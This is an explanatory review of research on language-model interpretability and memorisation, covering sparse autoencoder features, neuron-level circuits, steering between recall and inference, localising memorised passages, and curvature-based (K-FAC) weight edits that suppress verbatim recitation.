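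The researchers had first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons still responded to unrelated things. This happens because sharing a neuron can improve predictions even if its output doesn't distinguish the inputs that share it. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the model predicts the token after that input perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on two of the inputs, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the average loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

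The SAE's features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. One researcher scored a sample of both without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not suggest what a typical neuron represented.

Some features did not correspond to any single neuron. One feature was active mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, only a small part of which was Arabic. The feature's direction involved at least 27 neurons, so a search for an Arabic neuron would have failed.

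The features also affected the model's predictions in ways that matched their labels. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. The SAE had been trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output, so this is good evidence that the feature was part of the model's computation.

The decomposition was incomplete. Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the feed-forward block's contribution to prediction. A dictionary with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

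### Why larger dictionaries give different features

Larger dictionaries also divided features into more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for Base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that its strings decoded to ordinary text.

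A larger dictionary can reveal distinctions that a smaller one misses. The third Base64 feature, for example, revealed one that nobody had thought to look for. But a larger dictionary isn't necessarily just a more detailed version of a smaller one. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics and physics, and features sometimes merged as well as split.

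The penalty alone can create some of these features. Suppose a model represents "the" and physics as two directions at right angles. When both are present at strength 1, a dictionary with only those two features has a penalty of $2\lambda$. A third feature, pointing halfway between them, could reconstruct the same activations by itself at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. An SAE with spare capacity would therefore tend to add a feature for "the" in physics, even if the model had no such feature. With 100 common words and 100 subjects, 200 features could describe every combination, but the penalty would favour up to 10,000, one for each pair.

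Bricken and colleagues accept that the penalty may have this effect, but think the model probably does represent some combinations separately. If it only added its predictions for "the" to those for physics, it could not sharply favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics text. We can't tell from the SAE alone whether the model represents these combinations separately.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of features may exist, which smaller dictionaries summarise. They also accept that the correct number of features may not be well defined. For example, if a model represents the days of the year as a continuous circle, we could divide the circle into 12 features or 365, and neither would be the true number.

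An investigator who counts the features sharing a neuron has to say which dictionary they used, because the count can change with the dictionary's size. Two Base64 features on one neuron might be a single feature in a smaller dictionary, while Base64 and Korean text are more likely to remain separate.

### Can an SAE recover the true features?

Even if a true set of features exists, an SAE may not recover it. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified SAE mathematically and found that it generally fails to recover the features unless they are extremely sparse.

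In one example, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. The activations are therefore 0.5 and $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The SAE outputs feature strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the first feature appears to be the strongest and the third appears to be absent. This error cannot happen when only one feature is present at a time.

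Different combinations of features can produce the same activations, as with the pentagon of features, so part of the limitation comes from the model rather than the SAE. The SAE may then fail to recover what was in the text but still correctly represent what the layer passes on.

The result applies to an SAE with no bias terms and no penalty on feature strength, and it assumes that features occur independently. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to the more polysemantic dimensions, which improved the features in their experiments.

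Recovering a feature also doesn't by itself show what the feature does. An SAE feature is usually labelled by the text that activates it most strongly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that this label covers only the encoder's side. The decoder determines what the feature adds to the model's activations, which can be quite different. Liu and Deng therefore calculated directly from the weights which tokens activate each feature and which tokens it makes more likely.

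A feature passed the researchers' test if its ten highest-ranked tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. When they tested the tokens that each feature makes more likely, about a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models passed, on average across layers. Removing features that had passed usually changed the expected token's score far more than removing other features active at the same position.

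The one-quarter figure depends heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each one so that half the features in a chosen layer would pass it. If the three criteria had been independent, an eighth of that layer's features would have passed all three, whatever the features were like. Failing the test is also not evidence that a feature is meaningless. The test favours features for word forms, so a feature that promoted "physician", "stethoscope" and "surgery" could represent a general concept and still fail on spelling. Other features may fail because they have a different function, such as directing attention in the next layer.

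### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of connected units that produce a particular behaviour. They found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as those made of SAE features. This challenges researchers' expectation that explanations in terms of neurons would be too complicated, which was partly why SAEs became popular.

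Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the strength of this preference. To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units under study fixed. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything fixed and 3.8 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model free. A complete circuit should then leave almost none of the preference.

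About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, counting a neuron once for each word where it mattered. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the components of the feed-forward block's output instead of the activations inside it, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. A better method of estimating which neurons matter closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs.

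Using neurons also avoids some problems that SAEs introduce. An SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained, and a specific feature can fire instead of a general one in some cases that the general one should cover. For instance, the Arabic feature did not fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", but another Arabic feature did.

A neuron can belong to a circuit without having a single meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas could be part of the circuit for subject-verb agreement, and its response to formulas wouldn't affect the test because the test sentences contain none. If a circuit is small, few neurons matter for the task, but those neurons may do something unrelated in other text. An investigator could trace a circuit for each context in which a neuron fires and check whether it works with the same other neurons each time. If the other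 neurons differ between French and licences, that would suggest the neuron carries separate features.

### Clean features can still store text

If an SAE perfectly separates the contexts in which a neuron fires, the layer's activations contain enough information to tell those contexts apart. This doesn't show that the features generalise, because an SAE can separate a memorised passage from all other text as cleanly as it separates French.

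Bricken and colleagues found what they describe as apparent memorisation in their one-layer model. The phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE" appears at the top of many open-source software files. In one of the larger dictionaries, a sequence of features predicted part of this phrase word by word, each responding to a very specific point in the text. Their dictionaries also included a feature for French and one for "prime factors", so the same 512 neurons supported a general property, an item of vocabulary and a piece of apparently memorised text.

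The licence wording is close to the border between a phrase and a passage, because lawyers also use it in new contracts. An investigator could test the features on such contracts, then on versions that replace "FITNESS" with "SUITABILITY" or put the clause in lower case. Features that fire only on the exact capitalised wording found in licence files are better described as stored text, while features that fire on the clause however a lawyer words it are closer to detecting a legal concept.

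The features for this phrase appeared only in dictionaries with relatively many features. A smaller dictionary might cover the same text with one feature for legal language or capital letters, which would fire on many new documents and seem to generalise. Passing the test on new documents would not rule out memorisation, because the broad feature could be hiding the narrow ones, so the test is worth repeating with a larger dictionary.

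Once an SAE has separated the features, an investigator can also remove them one at a time. Subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the layer's activations removes feature $i$'s contribution and leaves the others in place. Removing a neuron that helps represent French, "social security" and a licence would disturb all three, so if the model then recited the licence less accurately, the result would be hard to interpret. Removing only the licence feature is a more precise test, provided the SAE has found a feature the model uses.

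## Testing whether a neuron drives recall or inference

The text that activates a neuron suggests what the neuron does, but not whether the model uses it to recall a stored answer or to infer a new one. To test that directly, an investigator needs inputs for which the model could either recall or infer an answer, and for which the two answers would differ.

A familiar trick question is whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of steel is heavier. If the investigator changes it to two kilograms of steel, a model that repeats the usual answer will say they weigh the same, while a model that compares the weights will choose the steel. The investigator then makes small changes that shouldn't matter, such as naming the steel first, and looks for cases where the model switches answers. Each switch gives a matched pair of nearly identical inputs, one that led to recall and one that led to inference.

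If a neuron's activation differs consistently within many such pairs, the subject of the text is unlikely to be the reason. Comparing recited poems with solved sums would not rule out the subject, because the neuron might respond to poetry. Finally, the investigator changes the neuron's activation to see whether the model's answer switches.

### Two tasks with planted answers

In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on groups of units. They planted the memorised answers, so they knew which ones came from memory.

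In the first task, the model reads a few statements and answers a question about a colour. For example, if it reads that Rose is an eagle, Rose is crimson and Vicky is an eagle, it can infer that Vicky is crimson too. But in training each name also goes with a fixed colour, which for Vicky might be red. Answering "crimson" counts as generalisation, and answering "red" counts as memorisation.

In the second task, the model adds four numbers between 1 and 999. The researchers chose ten pairs of numbers, such as 91 and 497. When one of these pairs came third and fourth in a training sum, the researchers replaced the total with an arbitrary code. For 21 + 285 + 91 + 497, answering with the total (894) counts as generalisation, and answering with the code counts as memorisation.

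They trained GPT-2 from scratch on each task, using the larger GPT-2 Medium for colours, and stopped when the model gave a mixture of both kinds of answer. For the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, they kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

To create matched pairs, they reordered the statements or swapped the first two numbers, which changes neither the correct answer nor the planted one. They kept the pairs in which the model switched between memorisation and generalisation. This gave 80,000 pairs per task for GPT-2 and either 13,000 or 6,500 for LLaMA. For each unit $i$, they calculated the neuron-wise mean difference:

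$$\Delta_i = \bar{h}_i^{\text{gen}} - \bar{h}_i^{\text{mem}}$$

The two terms are the unit's average activations when the model generalises and when it memorises. The differences were small in early layers and larger in later ones.

Huang and colleagues then selected the 5% or 10% of units whose activations correlated most strongly with the model's behaviour. To steer the model from memorisation to generalisation, they shifted each one:

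$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\Delta_i$$

Suppose a unit's activation averages 0.2 when the model memorises and 0.7 when it generalises. With $\alpha = 1$, the shift moves it from 0.2 to 0.7. With $\alpha = 5$, which the experiments used in two of the four main settings, the shift moves it to 2.7, far beyond either average. Shifts in the opposite direction steer the model towards memorisation. The control applied the same shifts to randomly chosen units.

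| Model and task | Steered towards | Success with selected units | Success with random units | Neither answer, selected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | Generalisation | 83.7% | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2, colours | Memorisation | 35.8% | 2.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-2, sums | Generalisation | 70.3% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2, sums | Memorisation | 67.6% | 0% | 17.7% |
| LLaMA, colours | Generalisation | 65.9% | 73.2% | 14.6% |
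| LLaMA, colours | Memorisation | 50.9% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| LLaMA, sums | Generalisation | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| LLaMA, sums | Memorisation | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |

In GPT-2, the choice of units clearly mattered. Steering towards memorisation on the colour task worked least well, and nearly a third of the answers matched neither the context nor the planted colour.

The LLaMA results are less clear. On colours, random units produced generalisation slightly more often than the selected ones. The percentages would fit 30 and 27 successes out of 41 questions, so the two probably did about equally well. On sums, the random shifts made every answer wrong, whether judged as recall or as inference. Because these shifts broke the model, they can't show how often milder random ones would have caused the same switch.

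Huang and colleagues conclude that generalisation is the more robust, default state and that memorisation is easily disrupted. In support, they write that only 8.4% of GPT-2's memorised colours survived random shifts, but according to their table, 86.8% survived and 8.4% switched to generalisation. Most of the support for their conclusion therefore comes from LLaMA's results on colours, where 12.2% of memorised answers survived, compared with 96.4% of inferred ones.

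A supplementary task gave weaker results. LLaMA had to decode 13 letters, but ten planted three-letter endings called for a code instead. Steering towards decoding worked 30.8% of the time with the selected units and 25.6% with random ones. Steering towards the planted code worked 29.4% of the time with the selected units and 0% with random ones.

### Do the same units work elsewhere?

Huang and colleagues retrained the LLaMA adapters from a different random start and reused the units they had already selected. On colours, steering succeeded 62.5% of the time towards generalisation and 54.8% towards memorisation. On sums, the figures were 77.1% and 57.4%. The units are therefore not specific to one adapter, but because both adapters use the same original model, the result doesn't show that similar units would appear in a model trained again from scratch.

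They also tested units from each task on the other task. Units from the sums task steered the colour task towards generalisation 65.9% of the time and towards memorisation 22.8% of the time. Units from the colour task did worse, steering the sums task towards generalisation 15.4% of the time and towards memorisation 9.3% of the time.

The 65.9% is not strong evidence of transfer, because random units achieved 73.2% on the same task. The 22.8% is more convincing, because random units achieved only 1.8%. For both transfer tests, the researchers also used a harsher control, which applied random shifts of any size up to the largest in the original intervention. This control left no recognisable answers, so its success rate of zero is little evidence of whether the selected units are special.

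### What this says about a polysemantic neuron

The units here are coordinates of the normalised hidden state, each of which combines the effects of thousands of neurons. They are not feed-forward neurons, and neither were the units in the studies of BERT and of activation ranges. The researchers also shifted many coordinates at once (10% of those in GPT-2 Medium, or about 2,460). They didn't measure what else these coordinates respond to, so the study doesn't show whether polysemantic units memorise more or less than others.

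Some of the units may reflect the answer more than whether the model recalled or inferred it. On the sums task, every memorised answer is a code and every inferred answer is a number, so a late-layer unit's activation could differ just because the model is about to write a code. The colour task is better in this respect because both answers are colours.

That task has a different weakness because it sets memory against context. A unit that makes the model rely more on its prompt would look like a generalisation unit, even if it also made the model repeat false statements from the prompt. Memorised answers in these tasks are also wrong by design, whereas a real model often recalls correct answers. When recall and inference lead to the same answer, this test can't distinguish them.

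The method still works for a single feed-forward neuron. The investigator can record the neuron's activation on matched pairs, then run one half of each pair with the activation set to its average over the other halves. A neuron that helps to identify Vicky might be equally active in both halves, because the model needs her name either way. A neuron could therefore play a part in recall even if the investigator finds no difference between the halves.

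### Can researchers trace memorised text to particular neurons?

Early evidence that a few neurons might drive recall came from image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of training images random wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. Taking one image at a time, they removed the neurons most important to it until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. A "neuron" here could be a whole channel, which is a group of units that detect the same pattern across the image. The important neurons were scattered across layers.

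Storage may explain only part of the difference. If a picture of a cat is labelled "truck", the network's general features still push the prediction towards "cat", so removing a few neurons may be enough to change the prediction to "cat". If the picture is labelled correctly, the general features support the prediction that the researchers are trying to change.

The search is harder in language models because a memorised passage contains many predictions. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested five search methods on feed-forward neurons. In one test, they trained the output weights of a small random set of neurons to store a new sentence, then checked whether each method could find those neurons. In the other, they removed the neurons that each method linked to a passage the model had already memorised.

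Removing the 0.5% of neurons that the best method identified in Pythia-6.9B, about 2,600, made the model lose an average of 57.7% of the target passage's tokens. But it also damaged recall of other memorised passages, so the methods had found neurons that mattered for recall but were not specific to one passage. This could be because passages share neurons in superposition, or because these neurons support recitation in general.

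Some of the components important for recall may not be feed-forward neurons. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M could continue word for word for 50 tokens. Many layers were involved, but one attention head in an early layer stood out. It attended mainly to rare, distinctive words. In one case, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation made the first mistake come 45 tokens earlier.

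With such replacements, an investigator can apply the matched-input test to naturally memorised text. The model recites the passage when given the original opening, but usually produces a different, plausible continuation when given the altered one. The investigator would also need to make the same replacement in passages the model has not memorised, in case the neuron responds to the replaced word itself.

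Researchers do not agree on where memorisation happens in a language model. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) forced models to learn wrong labels on 12 language classification tasks and found that the layers involved in memorisation depended on the task.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each weight in Pythia models contributed to learning particular passages. Setting a tiny fraction of the weights to zero stopped almost all recitation of those passages and raised the loss on comparison passages by less than 0.1. Most of these weights were in attention layers. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could be enough.

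One head is unlikely to contain all those passages. It may instead perform a step needed to recite any of them, such as finding the distinctive words in the opening. The recitation test was also strict. The model had to produce 32 tokens without a mistake, so it could fail even if most of the stored information remained. If the probability of getting each token right fell from 99.9% to 95%, and mistakes were independent, the chance of a perfect recitation would fall from 97% to 19%.

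A successful edit doesn't prove where a model stores something. Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could change a fact by editing weights outside the location that standard methods identified for it. Later weights can override what earlier ones supply. Similarly, shifting a unit in LLaMA might change an answer even if the unit doesn't store it.

### When removing a neuron gives a false reading

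The usual check on a suspected memorising neuron is to remove it and compare how much recitation and general ability each get worse. This comparison can easily mislead if the neuron is polysemantic. The table gives invented figures for the increase in loss after removing each of three neurons.

| What the neuron carries | Memorised licence | New licences | French text | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
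| The memorised licence only | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| The memorised licence and French | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Legal language in general | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose French makes up 10% of the general test text and new licences make up 1%. Removing the second neuron then raises the average loss by about 0.015, while removing the third raises it by only 0.003. The second neuron's role in the licence is pure memorisation, unrelated to its effect on French, and the third neuron generalises about licences. An investigator who looked only at the average loss would wrongly conclude that the second neuron was more important for general ability and less likely to store text.

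Comparing with new licences gives the right answer for all three. An investigator should therefore measure the damage separately for each kind of text the neuron fires on, and compare each memorised passage with unseen text of the same kind.

Removing a neuron can also make it seem to store memorised text when it doesn't. If a neuron helps the model handle capital letters, removing it could spoil a licence written in capitals, even though the neuron stores none of the wording. Repeating the test on unseen text in capitals would reveal this. The replacement value matters too, because fixing a neuron at zero can disturb later layers if its activation is rarely near zero.

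In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model on simple stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. Trying to remove memorised ordinary stories harmed the model's general performance more than trying to remove memorised random strings. They suggest that the model memorises natural text partly by reusing what it knows about language. If so, even perfectly separating the features within a neuron might leave some that serve both memorisation and generalisation. Curvature-based editing tries to separate directions in the weights instead of neurons.

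### Confining memorisation during training

If memorised text is hard to isolate after training, developers could try to control where the model stores it. Maini and colleagues did this in image classifiers by keeping some neurons active for every image and assigning others to particular images. When they switched off the assigned neurons, accuracy on mislabelled training images fell from 99.3% to 3.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but many of the newly misclassified images were ambiguous or unusual. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

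For language models, Ghosal and colleagues first tried a stricter division, in which repeated text could update only the "memorisation" neurons and all other text could update only the rest. The model learned less well because the repeated text could not update most of its neurons. Removing the memorisation neurons also made its predictions worse, because the other neurons had adapted during training to working alongside them.

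Their alternative, MemSinks, keeps 70% of the feed-forward neurons active for all text and reserves the other 30% as a pool of "sink" neurons. Each document's identifier selects 30% of this pool, and repeated copies always select the same neurons. All documents reinforce general patterns in the shared neurons, but details of one document tend to fade there as the model trains on other text. Those details last longer in the sinks because fewer documents can overwrite them. Since the sinks are often switched off, the shared neurons also learn to work without them.

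After training on the stories, Ghosal and colleagues removed all the sink neurons. The model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation remained in the shared neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on more varied text, the method closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories.

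MemSinks depends on recognising repeated text. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%. The larger models trained on only 1 to 2 billion tokens, so its effect on abilities that appear at greater scale is unclear.

Each sink neuron is available for about 30% of documents, whatever their subjects, so it could look polysemantic in the same way as the neurons built to store facts. Researchers know which documents each sink neuron is available for, so such a model would be useful for trying out tests for memorising neurons before applying them to models where the location of stored information is unknown.

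## Testing whether recitation and general ability use different weights

An ordinary language model has no neurons reserved for repeated text, but recitation and general ability may depend on different weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They ranked directions in a model's weights by how much its predictions on ordinary text depend on them, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and measured which abilities the model lost.

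### The recitation test

The standard test for verbatim memorisation gives the model the first $k$ tokens of an $n$-token passage from its training data. The model continues by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) defines the passage as memorised if the model produces the other $n-k$ tokens exactly.

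Merullo and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens, produced the next 48. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,000 memorised passages and used half to choose settings and half to measure results. They also collected 512 historical quotations for which the model could supply the last eight tokens.

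Morris and colleagues found that a model can also complete a training passage by generalising. One passage Merullo and colleagues used was a run of numbers that reached 127, 137, 147, and a model that can count in tens could at least begin the continuation. Eichin and colleagues excluded passages with repeating patterns from their tests for this reason.

Researchers can also test for recitation by showing the model the true passage and checking its prediction at each position, without letting it generate anything, but this shortcut can mislead. Greedy decoding will reproduce the passage if every prediction is right, but otherwise the model's first mistake changes the context for everything it generates afterwards. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, accepted partial matches when they searched for candidates this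 way in OLMo-7B. Only 634 of the 6,831 candidates came close to the original when the model had to generate the text itself.

### Why memorised text can look both sharp and flat

Loss curvature measures how quickly a model's loss rises as its weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving a distance $t$ in a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$$

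With $t = 0.1$, the loss rises by 0.05 along a sharp direction with curvature 10, but by only 0.00005 along a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.01.

Earlier research linked memorisation to sharp curvature, because a small change to the right weights can spoil an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues instead suppress memorisation by removing flat directions. The two approaches seem opposed because the earlier work measured the loss on one example at a time, while Merullo and colleagues average it over many.

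Suppose a model has memorised two examples, using a separate weight direction for each and a third direction for both. The curvatures in the table are invented. The last column shows the case of 1,000 memorised examples, each with its own direction.

| Weight direction | Example 1 | Example 2 | Average of the two | Average over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used only by example 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.01 |
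| Used only by example 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Used by every example | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When curvature is measured on example 1 alone, the sharpest direction is the one that stores that example. When it is averaged over two examples, the shared direction is already the sharpest, and over 1,000 examples the private directions are almost flat. Dilution is a better description of this than Merullo and colleagues' statement that the private directions largely cancel out, because the kind of curvature they use is never negative.

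The ranking can't distinguish a direction that stores a passage from one that represents something general but rare, such as Welsh grammar, because few inputs use either, so both are flat. Text that is repeated often enough could also begin to look like shared structure. If ten of the 1,000 examples were copies of example 1, its direction would have an average curvature of 0.1, ten times that of the others.

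The loss may not curve sharply around every memorised passage. Eichin and colleagues measured the size of the loss gradient, which is related to curvature, on passages that Pythia models had memorised, and found that it was larger for passages that had appeared more than five times in training than for rarer ones. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image generators, curvature with respect to the input can show that a model has begun to memorise, but not how often it copies a particular image.

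### How K-FAC ranks weight directions

A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs contains 44 million weights. A full table of its curvature would need about two quadrillion entries, one for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues instead used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables:

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^T], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^T]$$

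$F$ is the Fisher information, a standard measure of curvature for models that predict probabilities. At each token, $a$ lists the matrix's inputs, and $g$ lists how much the loss would change for a slight rise in each output. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tokens, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the other.

To see where this comes from, change the weight matrix by a small amount $t$ in the direction $uv^T$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. The matrix's output changes by $t(v \cdot a)u$, so the loss changes by about $t(v \cdot a)(u \cdot g)$. The curvature in this direction is the average square of that effect, divided by $t^2$:

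$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot a)^2 (u \cdot g)^2\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot a)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot g)^2\big]$$

If $v$ is one of the main directions (eigenvectors) of $A$, the first average on the right is its eigenvalue $\mu$. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $G$, the second average is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. When both hold, the curvature is roughly $\lambda\mu$. A direction ranks highly if typical inputs activate it strongly and its output strongly affects the loss.

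K-FAC treats the two factors as independent, but *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that in practice they aren't, and that K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. Assuming independence could cause a large error for memorised text. For example, if both squared factors equal 1 on the same one token in 1,000 and 0 on all the others, the true curvature is 0.001, but K-FAC estimates it as 0.000001. K-FAC would therefore rank a direction used for a single passage even lower, which may help the method find such directions.

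Merullo and colleagues collected the two tables from about 20 million tokens of training text. They rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of directions, kept those with the highest curvature until they accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if $A$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $G$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four directions have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first accounts for 60% of the total, so the edit would remove the other three. They edited the two matrices that feed the gated neurons in layers 23, 24 and 25.

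Before editing anything, they checked whether memorised text used the low-ranked directions more than other text did. In layer 22, the inputs for memorised text were 23.1% stronger along the bottom half of the directions, while those for other text were 26% stronger along the top 10%. The differences are moderate, so both kinds of text use both ends of the ranking.

### What the edit removed

The researchers compared their edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet, from Sakarvadia and colleagues, learns which weights to delete so that the loss rises on a chosen set of memorised passages and stays low on other text. Singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks a matrix's directions by how much they contribute to the matrix, without using any text.

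| OLMo-2 7B | Exact recitation, training text | Exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The K-FAC edit greatly reduced recitation of quotations that weren't used to choose its settings. BalancedSubnet reduced it much less, even though it raised perplexity slightly more, so a general loss of quality can't easily explain the difference. But BalancedSubnet is designed to remove particular passages, and someone who wanted the model to forget one document might want the quotations left intact. BalancedSubnet also tended to replace memorised text with nonsense, such as "measure" repeated over and over, while the K-FAC model usually produced coherent text.

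K-FAC's advantage over SVD is much less clear. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SVD did slightly better on training text and perplexity, and the two methods differed by only about seven of the 512 quotations. In the 1-billion-parameter model, K-FAC left 27.7% of quotations intact and SVD left 39.6%, at similar perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's strongest directions may happen to line up with those that typical inputs use, in which case SVD would approximate K-FAC's ranking.

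Some of the edited model's continuations suggest that it fell back on general patterns. One memorised web page listed the HTML codes for headings, which stop at six, then moved on to italic text. The edited model reproduced headings five and six, then wrote "This is heading 7". Given the start of an Emily Dickinson poem, it produced new lines in a similar style. But it still recited the opening of the United States Constitution. Such famous text may be common enough in the training data for its directions to survive the edit, although a few examples aren't enough to establish this.

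The clearest evidence that general ability can survive the edit comes from image classifiers, which can memorise wrong labels for images whose correct labels are known. Merullo and colleagues trained one with random labels on 10% of its training images. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the correct label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the correct label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the memorised labels had been interfering with what it had learned from the other images.

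A model that fails to recite a text may still store it. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that their K-FAC edit erases the text, and when they shifted the starting point of the prompts, the edited model's average exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) suggests that a small "trigger" circuit may control when a model uses memorised text, while the text is stored more widely. An edit could therefore disable the trigger and leave the text in place. To account for this, Hakimi and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts a passage as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, produced by several decoding methods, comes close to it.

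### From recitation to reasoning

The edit affected different abilities to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original score after the K-FAC edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the edit lowered the model's score from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore mainly damaged recall rather than the ability to understand the questions.

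Factual recall changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% for companies and their chief executives. This is consistent with rarer facts depending on directions that fewer inputs use. The ordering by frequency is approximate because it came from measurements on an earlier OLMo model.

In mathematics, much of the damage seems to affect calculation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Either would produce flat directions, so a low rank doesn't show that the model memorised its arithmetic.

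The higher scores in logical reasoning are weak evidence that reasoning improved. The 106% figure comes from a test of true-or-false expressions, where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 250. The paper's example of better reasoning on this test is also unconvincing, because both versions of the model wrongly evaluate "False or not True" as true, and the edited one reaches the right final answer only because it combines that mistake with a different operator.

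The percentages are also hard to compare across tasks, because a model that guessed would still keep about 65% of the original score on the true-or-false test but almost nothing on arithmetic with free answers. Logical reasoning did hold up, but the table may make the other tasks look more evenly spaced than they are.

BalancedSubnet harmed factual recall and arithmetic less than K-FAC did. It kept 98% of the original score on TriviaQA, answered from memory, and 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while K-FAC kept 83% and 66%. The two edited models had similar perplexity, so perplexity alone would not have shown the difference.

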